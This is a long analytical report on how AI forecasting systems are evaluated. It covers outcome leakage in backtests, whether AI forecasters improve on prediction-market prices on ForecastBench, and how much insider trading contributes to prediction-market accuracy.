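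The jump method found the leak at the right date but overestimated its benefit. It measured a jump of 0.052 for the leaking twin and 0.012 for the clean one, while the leak's true average benefit was 0.024 per question. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the leaking twin lean towards "no" on later questions too and reduced its accuracy there. A jump at the cutoff can therefore include a loss of accuracy on later questions as well as the leak's benefit on earlier ones.

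Tests of commercial and open models in real use mostly did not detect leakage. None of four leading models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with two models whose cutoffs came later. The comparison with GPT-5 found no significant leakage in any of five models, although all five had looked suspicious on the simple check. But the smallest leak these tests could reliably detect was between about 0.05 and 0.11, so they would probably miss a leak of 0.03.

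GPT-5.5 was the exception. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that earlier OpenAI models made before the outcomes existed, so Zhang and Stadie could compare GPT-5.5's backtest with forecasts that couldn't have used leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124. This is fairly good evidence of a leak, but its size is uncertain because only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the same test found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates when no leak should have begun or ended. A separate comparison with other companies' models found a drop of 0.034, which could be due to chance.

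### Replaying the past from an archive

Measuring a leak afterwards is difficult, so many researchers try to prevent it instead. The obvious way to prevent leaks through search is to replace the live web with a collection of old pages.

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit forums, written between January 2024 and January 2026. Each has an exact creation time, and the archived text stays the same even if the author later edits the original. The forecaster gets a Polymarket question and a past date, and a database rule limits every search to documents created before that date. The rule doesn't depend on a search engine's estimate of a page's age or on the model following instructions.

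They tested nine open models on 216 markets, with and without the archive. Search improved the Brier scores of eight. The largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models that they tested improved most in percentage terms, by 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. Clean search helped more here than in El Lahib and colleagues' study, where leak-free web pages hardly helped.

But the archive helped only on some subjects. Across eight of the models, search corrected 16 more sports forecasts than it spoiled, but in entertainment it spoiled 31 more than it corrected. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always "no". The models mostly forecast "no" without search, but when they could search, they retrieved fans' predictions of a hit and used that enthusiasm as evidence.

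The way Ye and colleagues selected questions probably exaggerates the benefit of search. They used an automated search of the Reddit archive to score how strongly it supported the outcome that actually occurred, and kept only markets with strong evidence. This favours questions on which reading Reddit leads to the right answer, and nobody could have known at the time which questions those were. It is a subtler form of the problem with questions that give away their own answers. They also chose nearly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes, although 83% of the settled markets they started from had ended in "no", so the test penalises forecasters who sensibly lean towards "no".

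The archive also doesn't prevent leakage from what a model learned in training. Ye and colleagues avoided that problem by using models older than the questions. Testing a newer model requires newer questions, but the archive ends in January 2026, so its evidence for those questions will be increasingly out of date.

*Bench to the Future*, a series of tests from the forecasting company FutureSearch, stays closer to ordinary web research. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) saved tens of thousands of web pages for each question when they wrote it, before anyone knew the outcome. They reported that forecasts from the stored pages were comparable to live forecasts made with the open internet.

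*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and settled by the end of that year. Each question has about 10,100 stored pages. A forecast takes five or six minutes and costs between $0.14 and $0.55. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.143, GPT-5.4 0.151 and Grok 4.20 0.165.

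Stored pages let researchers repeat an experiment under the same conditions. FutureSearch used this to build a forecaster that combines several techniques, such as averaging repeated runs and correcting biases, and it scored 0.119. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that this system may be overfitted to these questions, so part of its advantage could disappear on new ones. A backtest can therefore overstate accuracy even if no outcome leaks, because developers keep whatever worked on it.

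The search tool sends each query to today's Google, removes any result that isn't in the store, and shows the model the old version of the rest. El Lahib and colleagues point out that current rankings still determine the order of the old pages, as in the "Wuhan" search, so the order can leak later information.

A stored collection can also leave out something that a real forecaster would have found. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them its forecast was on the wrong side of 50% every time. They can't tell whether the crucial page was missing, the question was too hard, or something unlikely happened. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of fixed collections in general. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) adds that tests on fixed collections stop AI systems from using tools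 that need the live web, so the results may not show how a system performs in normal use.

Newer models also make the questions obsolete. By April 2026, the second edition was unsuitable for Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January and whose forecasts appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. *FutureSim* (2026), which releases news articles to the forecaster day by day, has the same problem. Its 330 questions were settled between January and March 2026, so it will need new ones for models trained on text from that spring.

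FutureSearch's third edition, which it ran between June and August 2026, came close to this limit as soon as it was released. Its 2,386 questions date from late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5, the best single model with a score of 0.120, has a training cutoff in May. FutureSearch therefore checked for leaks. It asked Opus 5 about five hard-to-guess events from May, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and the model got all five wrong. Its knowledge of events seemed to fade around March. Opus 5 also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of its rivals, and its lead was no larger on questions settled soon after its cutoff.

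These checks make widespread memorisation unlikely, but a model that can't name a winner may still have picked up slight information about other outcomes, and the formula shows how much even that can help. FutureSearch also accepts that Opus 5 may have searched more effectively because it knew that spring's news better. That knowledge is legitimate, but the other models' cutoffs go back as far as June 2025, so some of the differences between models in the ranking may reflect how recently they were trained.

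### Checking the date of every claim

Another approach is to let the model search freely and then inspect its reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* breaks the explanation for a forecast into individual factual claims, looks up when each first became public, and counts it as a leak if that was after the forecast date.

Some leaks hardly affect the answer, so the method also estimates how much each claim matters. It reruns the forecast with different combinations of claims and averages the change that each one makes, a calculation known as the Shapley value. The result is the leaked share of the reasoning:

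leaked share = (total influence of leaked claims) ÷ (total influence of all claims).

If three claims move a forecast by 30, 10 and 10 percentage points, and only the first is a leak, the leaked share is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%.

The same work introduces TimeSPEC, a system that tries to remove the leaks. A model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. A second step checks the date of every claim and rejects any dated after the cutoff. If it rejects any, the model searches again for older evidence, and the system checks the new reasons too. A final step makes the forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

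TimeSPEC removes most, but not all, of the leaks it can detect. On 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs, Qwen3.5's leaked share fell from 13.1% with ordinary date-filtered search to 1.8% with TimeSPEC, and its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. Claude Sonnet 4's leaked share fell from 4.7% to 0.8%, and its score barely changed. On another 827 questions, settled after the cutoffs so that any real leak had to come from search, TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share from 17–19% to 3–4%.

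Three further experiments with Qwen3.5 show how much the effect depends on the subject. The model ranked stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, predicted the salaries in basketball players' new contracts, and forecast US Supreme Court decisions. A perfect score is 1 on each task, and a random ranking of stocks scores 0.5 on average.

| Task | Score with date-filtered search | Leaked share | Score with TimeSPEC | Leaked share |
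|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns | 0.724 | 73.3% | 0.613 | 12.2% |
| Player salaries | 0.889 | 61.7% | 0.695 | 12.8% |
| Court decisions | 0.835 | 32.5% | 0.818 | 5.9% |

Nobody forecasting in December 2019 could have known that a pandemic would upend the stock market, so leaked information was very useful for predicting it. Court decisions depend mostly on older laws, precedents and arguments, so removing the leaks lowered the model's accuracy only slightly. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* treats the lost accuracy as a measure of how much of the original score was false. That is probably mostly right, but the date check can also reject legitimate evidence. It treats a claim dated only "2023" as if it came from December 31, so it might reject a fact from that January.

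A more serious weakness of TimeSPEC is that it can check only what the model writes down, not what it remembers. The final step limits the evidence the model is given but doesn't change what it learned in training. A model that remembers a court's ruling could still use properly dated arguments to support the right side. Li and colleagues' experiment on simulated ignorance suggests that this is a real danger. A low leaked share is therefore much better evidence that the search was free of leaks than that the forecast was.

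### Waiting for the outcome

A live test avoids these difficulties because the outcomes don't exist yet and so can't leak. The inflation B is therefore zero, and researchers don't need to estimate it. Zhang and Stadie recommend live tests whenever researchers have time to wait for the outcomes.

Waiting for questions to resolve is a serious problem for anyone developing a forecaster. A team that changes how its system searches might have to wait months to find out whether the change helped, and by then it may have replaced the model as well. According to FutureSearch, this pushes teams to release whatever looked good in development and rely on the public rankings to show how well it works. Waiting is hardly practical for a question such as whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040.

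Live tests are also hard to repeat. Once the outcomes are public, a new model has to answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, whereas with stored pages FutureSearch could run a new model on last year's questions. Live results can also vary a lot between rounds. Metaculus runs a short live tournament for AI systems every two weeks. FutureSearch's entry came first of 203 in the round that began on September 7, 2026. It then came fifth, seventh and, by October 19, 17th of 407. The field had doubled by then, but luck probably explains some of the fall.

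A sensible compromise is to use stored pages to develop a system and live questions to support any public claim about its accuracy. Stored pages give results quickly, but the scores may be somewhat inflated. Temporal leakage can't affect scores on live questions, though these take longer to collect and are noisier.

A live test excludes only information from after the forecast, so a system can still copy a market price unless a separate rule excludes prices. A live test also doesn't exclude secrets. If an official leaks a document in March about a decision due in April, a forecaster can find and use it in March without breaking any rule about dates.

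The other safeguards also miss inside information that is reflected in market prices. An archive can contain an old price that was moved by insider trading. TimeSPEC would approve the claim that the chance of a strike on Iran was 40% on Polymarket if that was the price on the forecast date, even if an insider's trades had pushed it there.

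## Do AI forecasters add anything to the market prices they are shown?

Most AI forecasters on ForecastBench have done worse than the market price. A few of the best may improve on it, but the evidence for this comes from small samples and backtests. This affects how to read the claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters, because on ForecastBench both groups could see a price before they answered.

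### How the price gets into the question

ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from public data series, such as whether there will be more riots in the Philippines than the recent average. The other half are called market questions and come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these sites have no trading, so the "price" there is the crowd's combined forecast. ForecastBench favours questions with a lot of activity and uses a language model to remove poor ones.

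The market price shown in a question is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, because Karger and colleagues record it when they draw up the questions and then need time to survey human forecasters. Dominus, a pseudonymous author who published the code for the analysis, compared that price with the price on the due date for 3,175 settled questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767 (lower is better). A system that can search the web could look up the newer price and do better than one that copies the price in the question.

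The 39 superforecasters who set the human benchmark in July 2024 also had the old market price. One explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

ForecastBench publishes two main rankings. In the baseline ranking, models get no market prices and no tools. In the tournament ranking, which people cite when they compare AI with superforecasters, models get the market prices, and teams can add search, extra training and anything else they want.

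Seeing the market price helped from the start. In ForecastBench's 2024 round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on market questions when it had the price and 0.133 with the same instructions but no price (lower is better). Superforecasters scored 0.074. Part of this improvement may have come from the scoring. ForecastBench scored forecasts on open questions by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast, which favours anyone who stays close to the crowd.

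### The dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 claim of parity on the tournament ranking. For each leading system, it calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an accuracy gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were really equally accurate. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Two entries from xAI had 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

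These values show no clear difference, but they don't rule one out. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled, and a sample that small can easily miss a modest gap. The institute also announced that Cassi's system had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named AI system to do so. But it cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

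The other main caveat is that the superforecasters answered different questions in 2024. ForecastBench has to adjust for this, and the institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment made this the centre of its reply, *Not So Fast*, later that month. It sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It objected that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed, and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. The teamwork objection is overstated, because Karger and colleagues report that the superforecasters could see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through the nine-day exercise. Good Judgment is right that they couldn't spend months updating their forecasts in response to news, as they normally would.

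The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On November 19, Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, still cited the July post as evidence of parity.

Metaculus has more recently compared professionals and AI systems over the same season. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best AI systems fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer (p = 0.935). This makes parity more believable, since the comparison doesn't depend on forecasts from 2024. But if the professionals and the AI systems all saw the same market price, the AI systems could match the professionals without adding anything to that price.

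### What a copier would score

ForecastBench's scoring makes it possible to work out what copying is worth. For each market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the market's:

adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²,

where p is the forecast, m is the market price on the due date and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. ForecastBench averages these scores and adds C, the market's average squared error over all the questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. It then converts the total to the 0–100 index in the same way as an ordinary Brier score.

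A forecaster who always submitted the market price on the due date would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. Copying the older price shown in the question would give an index of 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below the copier line.

These figures change as questions settle. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed and they still beat the market by the same amount. The index fell because the market did worse on the newer questions, which raised C. April and August scores are therefore not comparable.

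A forecaster can score better or worse than the market by luck, so Dominus also ran a stricter test on the 527 forecasters with at least 50 settled market questions. The test redrew each forecaster's questions at random 2,000 times to measure how much the average score varied. Of the 527, 442 did worse than the market by more than luck would explain. After a correction for the number of tests, none did better by more than luck would explain.

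The correction matters because 527 tests will produce some impressive results by chance. Dominus estimates that 90 of the entries could plausibly be equal to the market, and that luck alone would make about two of those appear to beat it. Two did, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that it is fair to judge these two without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's main human comparison, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was already leading, probably on many of the same questions.

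The test uses the adjusted score, which compares the 442 with the price on the due date. No question included that price, although Dominus describes the 442 as having lost to the price they were shown. Some that lost narrowly may have equalled or beaten the older price they saw, so the test doesn't show that every one of them should have copied it. The two leaders would also look better against the older price. Cassi's average advantage would grow from 0.022 to about 0.030 if its questions were typical. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because tournament systems have tools. That makes it the fairer standard for systems that can look the price up, but it is harsh on a model without tools.

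ForecastBench runs its own baseline models, which have no search, on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price they typically score 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%. With it they score 68.1, still below the 70.93 for copying the price. Nearly all of their accuracy came from the price, and their own changes to it made the forecasts less accurate overall.

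About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. If the price is 3% and that is the right probability, a model that answers 13% adds 0.01 to its expected squared error, which is large compared with the market's average error of 0.077. Language models' tendency to lean towards 50% therefore hurts their accuracy considerably on these questions. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%.

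### Why a close match doesn't prove copying

The suspicion that models copy market prices began in October 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, was ahead of several newer models on market questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger concluded in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 was just copying the prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It gave exactly the price it was shown on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

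They were probably right about GPT-4.5. It had no access to news, so it had no other way of knowing what had happened since its training, and so many exact matches are hard to explain by chance. But a high correlation alone would not have shown this. Suppose half the prices in a test are 3% and the other half are 97%, and a forecaster answers 10% to the first group and 90% to the second. The correlation is 1, although no forecast matches a price. Many ForecastBench prices are near 0% or 100%, so any competent forecaster's answers will correlate strongly with them.

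Counting the forecasts that nearly match the market price is a better check, but it is also inconclusive. One anonymous entry near the top of the ranking, called red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of its forecasts, and another, blue-turtle, on 58%. Their developers haven't published what the systems were shown. The systems may have copied the old price, looked up the new one, or read the same news as the traders and reached the same answer, especially on questions that were nearly decided.

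A forecaster can also see the price, research the question and decide that the price is right, as the superforecaster did with the 36%. The resulting forecast gets the same score as a copied price, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the system can forecast independently. A direct way to find out is to run the same system again without the price. Dominus could make this comparison only for ForecastBench's own baseline models, not for the outside entries at the top of the ranking. Good Judgment is therefore right that nobody has shown how much the leading systems depend on prices.

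### When a worse forecaster can still help

An AI forecaster may be less accurate than the market and still know something that traders have missed. To check for this, researchers can mix its forecasts with the price and see whether the mixture beats the price alone. Let A be the AI system's Brier score, M the market's, and w the weight on the AI system's forecast. Then

Brier score of the mixture = wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D,

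where D is the average squared gap between the AI system's forecast and the price. The first two terms are just a weighted average of the two scores. The last term is the benefit of combining forecasts that make different mistakes. If the AI system copies the price, D is zero and there is no benefit. If it is worse than the market, mixing in a little of its forecast helps as long as D is larger than A − M.

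Alur and colleagues combined forecasts from Bridgewater's AI system with market prices on 322 questions from busy prediction markets that settled in April and May 2025. They forecast each question as of five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. The AI system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better. The best mixture scored 0.106 and gave the AI system a weight of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.47. With that weight, a market price of 40% and an AI forecast of 70% would combine to about 50%.

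These scores give a D of about 0.045, so the AI system and the market typically differed by around 21 percentage points. The system was clearly not copying the market, and its disagreements with the market contained some useful information. However, the effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts, because five forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

Alur and colleagues tested search and prices separately on 76 ForecastBench market questions. When they withheld the price, they also blocked the main prediction market sites.

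| What produced the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AI without search or price | 0.116 |
| AI with price only | 0.103 |
| The price itself | 0.096 |
| AI with search only | 0.085 |
| AI with search and price | 0.075 |

The models without search follow the same pattern as ForecastBench's baseline models. Seeing the price makes their forecasts more accurate, but still less accurate than the price itself. With search, the AI system beat the price without seeing it, and did better still when it was shown the price. This is the best evidence here that a good system can do more than repeat the market. But 76 questions is a small sample, and if the search ran up to the date when forecasts were due, the system had ten days of news that the price supplied by ForecastBench couldn't reflect.

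These were also backtests, which is a particular problem when the aim is to find information that the market lacked, because a leaked outcome is such information. If a search result revealed the outcome, the AI system would disagree with the price and be right, and the leak would be counted as the system's insight.

Alur and colleagues looked for such leaks by having a language model inspect the search results. They checked 502 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had caught 16 of 25 leaks. They estimate that about 1.65% of all results contained a leak. When they replaced the forecasts on the most suspicious questions with 50%, the overall Brier score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. That is reassuring for ForecastBench, but the check did not cover the 322 questions from busy markets, where they found the weight of a third. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has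 matched superforecasters, does not treat backtests of this kind as conclusive because leaks are so common.

Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025, in which outcomes could not have leaked. They again withheld prices, although news articles sometimes quote them. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, the AI system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111. The sample is too small to show that the AI system was better, but it came close to the market's accuracy with little access to prices. Without search, it scored 0.361, far worse than answering 50% every time.

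### Guessing what executives will say

*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on contracts that should suit a language model. Kalshi runs "mention markets", which pay out if a company's executives use a particular word during their next earnings call, when they discuss results with investors. The researchers had GPT-5.1 forecast 856 of these contracts from 2025, covering 50 companies, as of a week before each call. One of the researchers works at Kalshi.

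GPT-5.1 scored 0.264 when given only the question, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Adding the transcript of the previous call and recent news improved its score to 0.199, and adding the market price improved it to 0.167. Telling the model to start from the price and adjust it only if the evidence justified a change brought the score to 0.147. The price alone scored 0.140, so the model's adjustments made the forecasts less accurate even with that instruction.

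Kim and colleagues then combined 70% of the price with 30% of the model's adjusted forecast, which scored 0.1392 against 0.1402 for the price alone. They present this as an improvement on the market, but they report no test of whether a difference of 0.001 could be luck. A few leaked search results could also explain a difference this small, since the calls had already taken place when the researchers ran the test.

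A model might add something when the market price is near 50%. On 70 contracts, the model's adjusted forecast and the price were on opposite sides of 50%. The price was closer to the truth in 42 of these cases, including most of those where it was far from 50%. But when the price was between 50% and 70%, the model was closer in 22 of 38. This is too few cases to be sure, but it fits Dominus's finding that forecasters compare best with the market when the price is near 50%.

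### Interest rates, where the market is hard to beat

The Financial Times compared how well an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Good Judgment describes this as a backtest that began with the November 2024 decision and included controls against leaked outcomes. The AI system did about as well as the market. Its explanation for the April 2026 meeting stated that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the one for September 2025 listed Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong.

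Superforecasters have apparently done better. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times analysis that found them on average 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Fed's decisions in 2024–2025. Good Judgment gives the example of September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates, but a market price of 93% has a squared error of only 0.005, so being certain improved the superforecasters' score very little, and they would have been penalized heavily if wrong.

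The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the test covers only about 14 decisions, many of them fairly predictable. It therefore can't show that AI systems in general lack the judgment to beat a market. The system tested is a plausible example of one that matches the market's accuracy by following its prices, though a model's explanation is not a reliable guide to what produced its forecast.

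Following the market is a weakness when traders overreact. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards expecting the Fed to stop raising rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. An AI system that relies on market trackers would probably have moved with the market.

### If the user only wants the best number

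Someone who has to make a decision may not care whether the AI system worked out the probability itself. If a market price makes the forecast more accurate, the system should use it, just as it should use an opinion poll. Bridgewater's system did better with the price than without it, and the superforecasters used prices too. Banning prices would make it easier to test the system's own forecasting ability, but it would also make the forecasts worse.

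This is a good argument for using market prices, but users can see those for free. Whether the AI system is worth paying for depends on how much it improves on them. Most entries on ForecastBench don't seem to, though the best may improve on them modestly, mainly on questions where the price isn't close to 0% or 100%.

A user who doesn't know that the forecast relied on a price can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the probability is 20% on Polymarket and 21% from an AI forecaster. The user may treat the forecast as confirmation from a second source and become more confident, even if the system got its 21% by reading Polymarket. Developers could prevent this by reporting the system's forecasts from both before and after it saw the price.

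The argument also applies only to questions that have a market. Alexander points out that prediction markets cover a small sample of general-interest questions, and that much of the appeal of AI forecasters is that they can answer others. A company that wants to know whether its supplier will go bankrupt probably has no price to consult. For such questions, the baseline models' 51.5 without prices may be too pessimistic, since those models can't search. Bridgewater's results without prices are more relevant and more encouraging, but those questions still came from markets, so people had already written clear rules for them and there was usually plenty of news to find.

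Scores that exclude prices may become harder to get. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline ranking. Bastani and colleagues also expect more capable models to look for prediction markets without being told to, so leaving the price out of the question won't be enough to keep it out of the forecast. A system that finds the price benefits from whatever the traders knew, including any information they had no right to use.

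## How much of a prediction market's accuracy comes from insiders?

Insiders probably account for very little of a prediction market's accuracy, averaged over all the questions people bet on. They trade on a small share of questions, often in the last hours before the event, and markets are accurate on many subjects where hardly anyone has inside information. Insiders contribute more on military action and a few other subjects where a small group knows the answer in advance. Nobody has measured their share directly, because trading records show what people bought but not what they knew.

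### How a secret moves a price

An insider's purchases push the price up, but the rise may not last. If other traders think the buyer was just excited, they sell until the price falls back. If they suspect the buyer has inside information, they stop selling at the old price, and some start buying too.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the rise that this suspicion justifies. Suppose a contract on a military strike stands at 17%, which is odds of 17 to 83, and someone makes a very large purchase. On an evening when a strike is coming, the chance of such a purchase is 50%. On any other evening it is 10%. The purchase is five times as likely if the strike is coming, so traders should multiply the odds by five:

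new odds = (17 ÷ 83) × (0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 85 ÷ 83.

The large purchase raises the traders' estimate of the probability of a strike from 17% to about 51%, even though they haven't learned who the buyer was or what the buyer had seen. An evening with no large purchase should lower the estimate from 17% to 10%, because such an evening has a 50% chance if the strike is coming and a 90% chance otherwise.

The result depends on how often ordinary traders make large purchases. Suppose a news scare brings in amateurs, which raises the chance of a large purchase to 40% when no strike is coming and 80% when one is. The same purchase is now only twice as likely if a strike is coming, and it justifies a price of 29%. The amateurs' trades make an insider harder to detect, but they also make the price reflect less of what the insider knows.

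Most orders move prices far less than this. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) analysed 6,223 markets from an archive of 1.2 billion trades. In the median market, a typical burst of buying or selling permanently shifted the price by about 0.15 percentage points. A little under half of the price movement lasted.

A secret can move a market's price much more when many people hear it. In February 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. The Wall Street Journal found, as Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) recount in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, that Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, members bet on what they had heard, and the price of "Yes" fell from roughly 70 cents to 30. Bezos did not attend. An AI forecaster that read the price after the fall would have made a better forecast because of the leak.

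Secrets can also spread between exchanges. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's political prices closely tracked those on Polymarket, on the betting exchange Betfair and at bookmakers. Traders profit by buying wherever a contract is cheaper, which keeps the prices close. An AI system that reads only Kalshi's prices may therefore still pick up a secret that someone used to trade on Polymarket, though the study didn't establish which exchange moved first.

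### Three suspicious bets

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, before dawn on January 3, 2026. In April, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army Special Forces master sergeant involved in planning the operation, with using classified information to bet on it. Van Dyke allegedly made 13 trades on Polymarket between December 27 and January 2, on contracts such as "Maduro out by January 31, 2026", for a profit of about $409,881 (Nechepurenko, 2026, *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*).

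A Polymarket account called "Magamyman" placed its first trade 71 minutes before news broke of the February 28 strike on Iran. At the time of that trade, the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. The account made about $553,000, according to Mitts and Ofir. They do not claim to know who owned it or what the owner knew.

Insiders may also trade on company secrets. Polymarket offered contracts on what would appear in Year in Search, Google's annual list of popular searches, and one trader made more than $1 million on them in late 2025. Dubach (2026), in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, reports that the trader won 22 of 23 bets and describes them as a suspected Google insider.

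These profits are a poor measure of how much insiders improve prices. One account in Nechepurenko's data opened on December 27, traded about $34,000 on Maduro's removal and made $409,882, almost exactly the sum in the indictment. If it held its contracts until they paid $1 each, it bought them for about 8 cents on average. The price therefore still implied only about an 8% chance of Maduro's removal while the account was buying, and an AI forecaster that copied it would have rated the event very unlikely.

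An insider makes a large profit only by trading while the price is still wrong. If other traders quickly guess the secret, the contracts become expensive and the insider makes much less. A large profit therefore shows that the secret was valuable and that much of it was not yet reflected in the price when the insider traded.

### The skilled three per cent

Gomez-Cram argues in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that a small minority of traders accounts for most of these markets' accuracy. The usual explanation is the wisdom of crowds, in which many people's errors cancel out. Gomez-Cram and three other researchers studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. They found that about 3% of accounts earned profits persistently, and that this group's trades moved prices towards the eventual outcomes.

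To separate skill from luck, the researchers simulated each account 10,000 times, keeping its choice of events, bet sizes, prices and timing but randomizing whether it bought or sold. They classified an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of its simulated profits. By this test, 3.14% of accounts were skilled.

Some accounts will pass a 95% threshold by luck, so the stronger evidence of skill is how often accounts qualified twice. The researchers randomly divided the events into two groups and tested the accounts on each. Of the accounts that qualified as skilled on one group, 44% also qualified on the other, compared with about 5% expected from luck alone. Published studies find a rate of about 10% for mutual fund managers.

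Traders can be skilled without having inside information. Nechepurenko points out that a skilled account could belong to someone who reads basketball injury news quickly, builds good weather models or spots price differences between exchanges. Sports made up about 35% of the trading volume and cryptocurrency another 19%. Gomez-Cram himself says the skilled accounts react to news as soon as it arrives, which is a legitimate advantage.

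The test also misses the most familiar kind of insider. An officer might open an account, bet on one operation and never trade again, and no statistical test can distinguish a single informed bet from a lucky guess. The researchers restricted their main analysis to accounts that had traded on at least ten events. Their method classified the three suspicious Maduro accounts as lucky winners.

They therefore ran a separate search for one-time insiders. It flagged accounts that opened in the week before an event, bet only on that event, stopped trading once it settled, and both traded and profited by at least $1,000. The search found 1,950 accounts, including the three Maduro ones. Together, the 1,950 accounts made about $29 million, an average of about $15,000 each, but half made less than $2,800.

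The direction of these accounts' trades strongly predicted the outcomes, as expected, since the search selected only accounts that had made a profit. However, their trading volume did not significantly reduce the gap between prices and outcomes. This is the most direct evidence available on how much insiders add to accuracy, and it suggests that they add little.

But the search is crude, because it misses insiders who use an old account or bet on two events, and it includes newcomers who joined during an exciting week, won once and left. Nobody has checked how many of the 1,950 had inside information.

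### $143 million of unusual profit

Mitts and Ofir looked for informed trading in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet (a trader's account on the blockchain) separately for each market. This is better suited to finding insiders than judging a wallet's whole record, because someone may have secret information about only one event.

The score combines five signals:

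- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's usual bets
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bet on one side

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 combinations, in which traders won 69.9% of the time. They report that this win rate is more than 60 standard deviations above chance, and estimate the unusual profit at about $143 million.

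The win rate is less impressive than it looks because the method uses profit as one of its five signals and so favours winning bets. A comparison with chance is fair only if the randomly shuffled data goes through the same selection. The average unusual profit per combination was only about $680, so most of the list must consist of much smaller wins than the famous cases.

Mitts and Ofir say $143 million is almost certainly a lower bound, because they left out positions below $500 and couldn't detect insiders who deliberately kept their bets small. This is a reasonable argument that total unusual profit was higher, but insiders could have made far less than $143 million if most of the flagged traders were skilled or lucky.

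### Long shots on war

The most suggestive evidence concerns military action. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, examined 66,425 long-shot bets, which it defined as cases where a wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, such bets should win no more than 35% of the time.

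| Type of market | Long-shot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| What one politician says or does | 14.7% |
| Elections and approval ratings | 23.5% |
| Decisions by governments and other institutions | 27.6% |
| Military and defence only | 51.8% |

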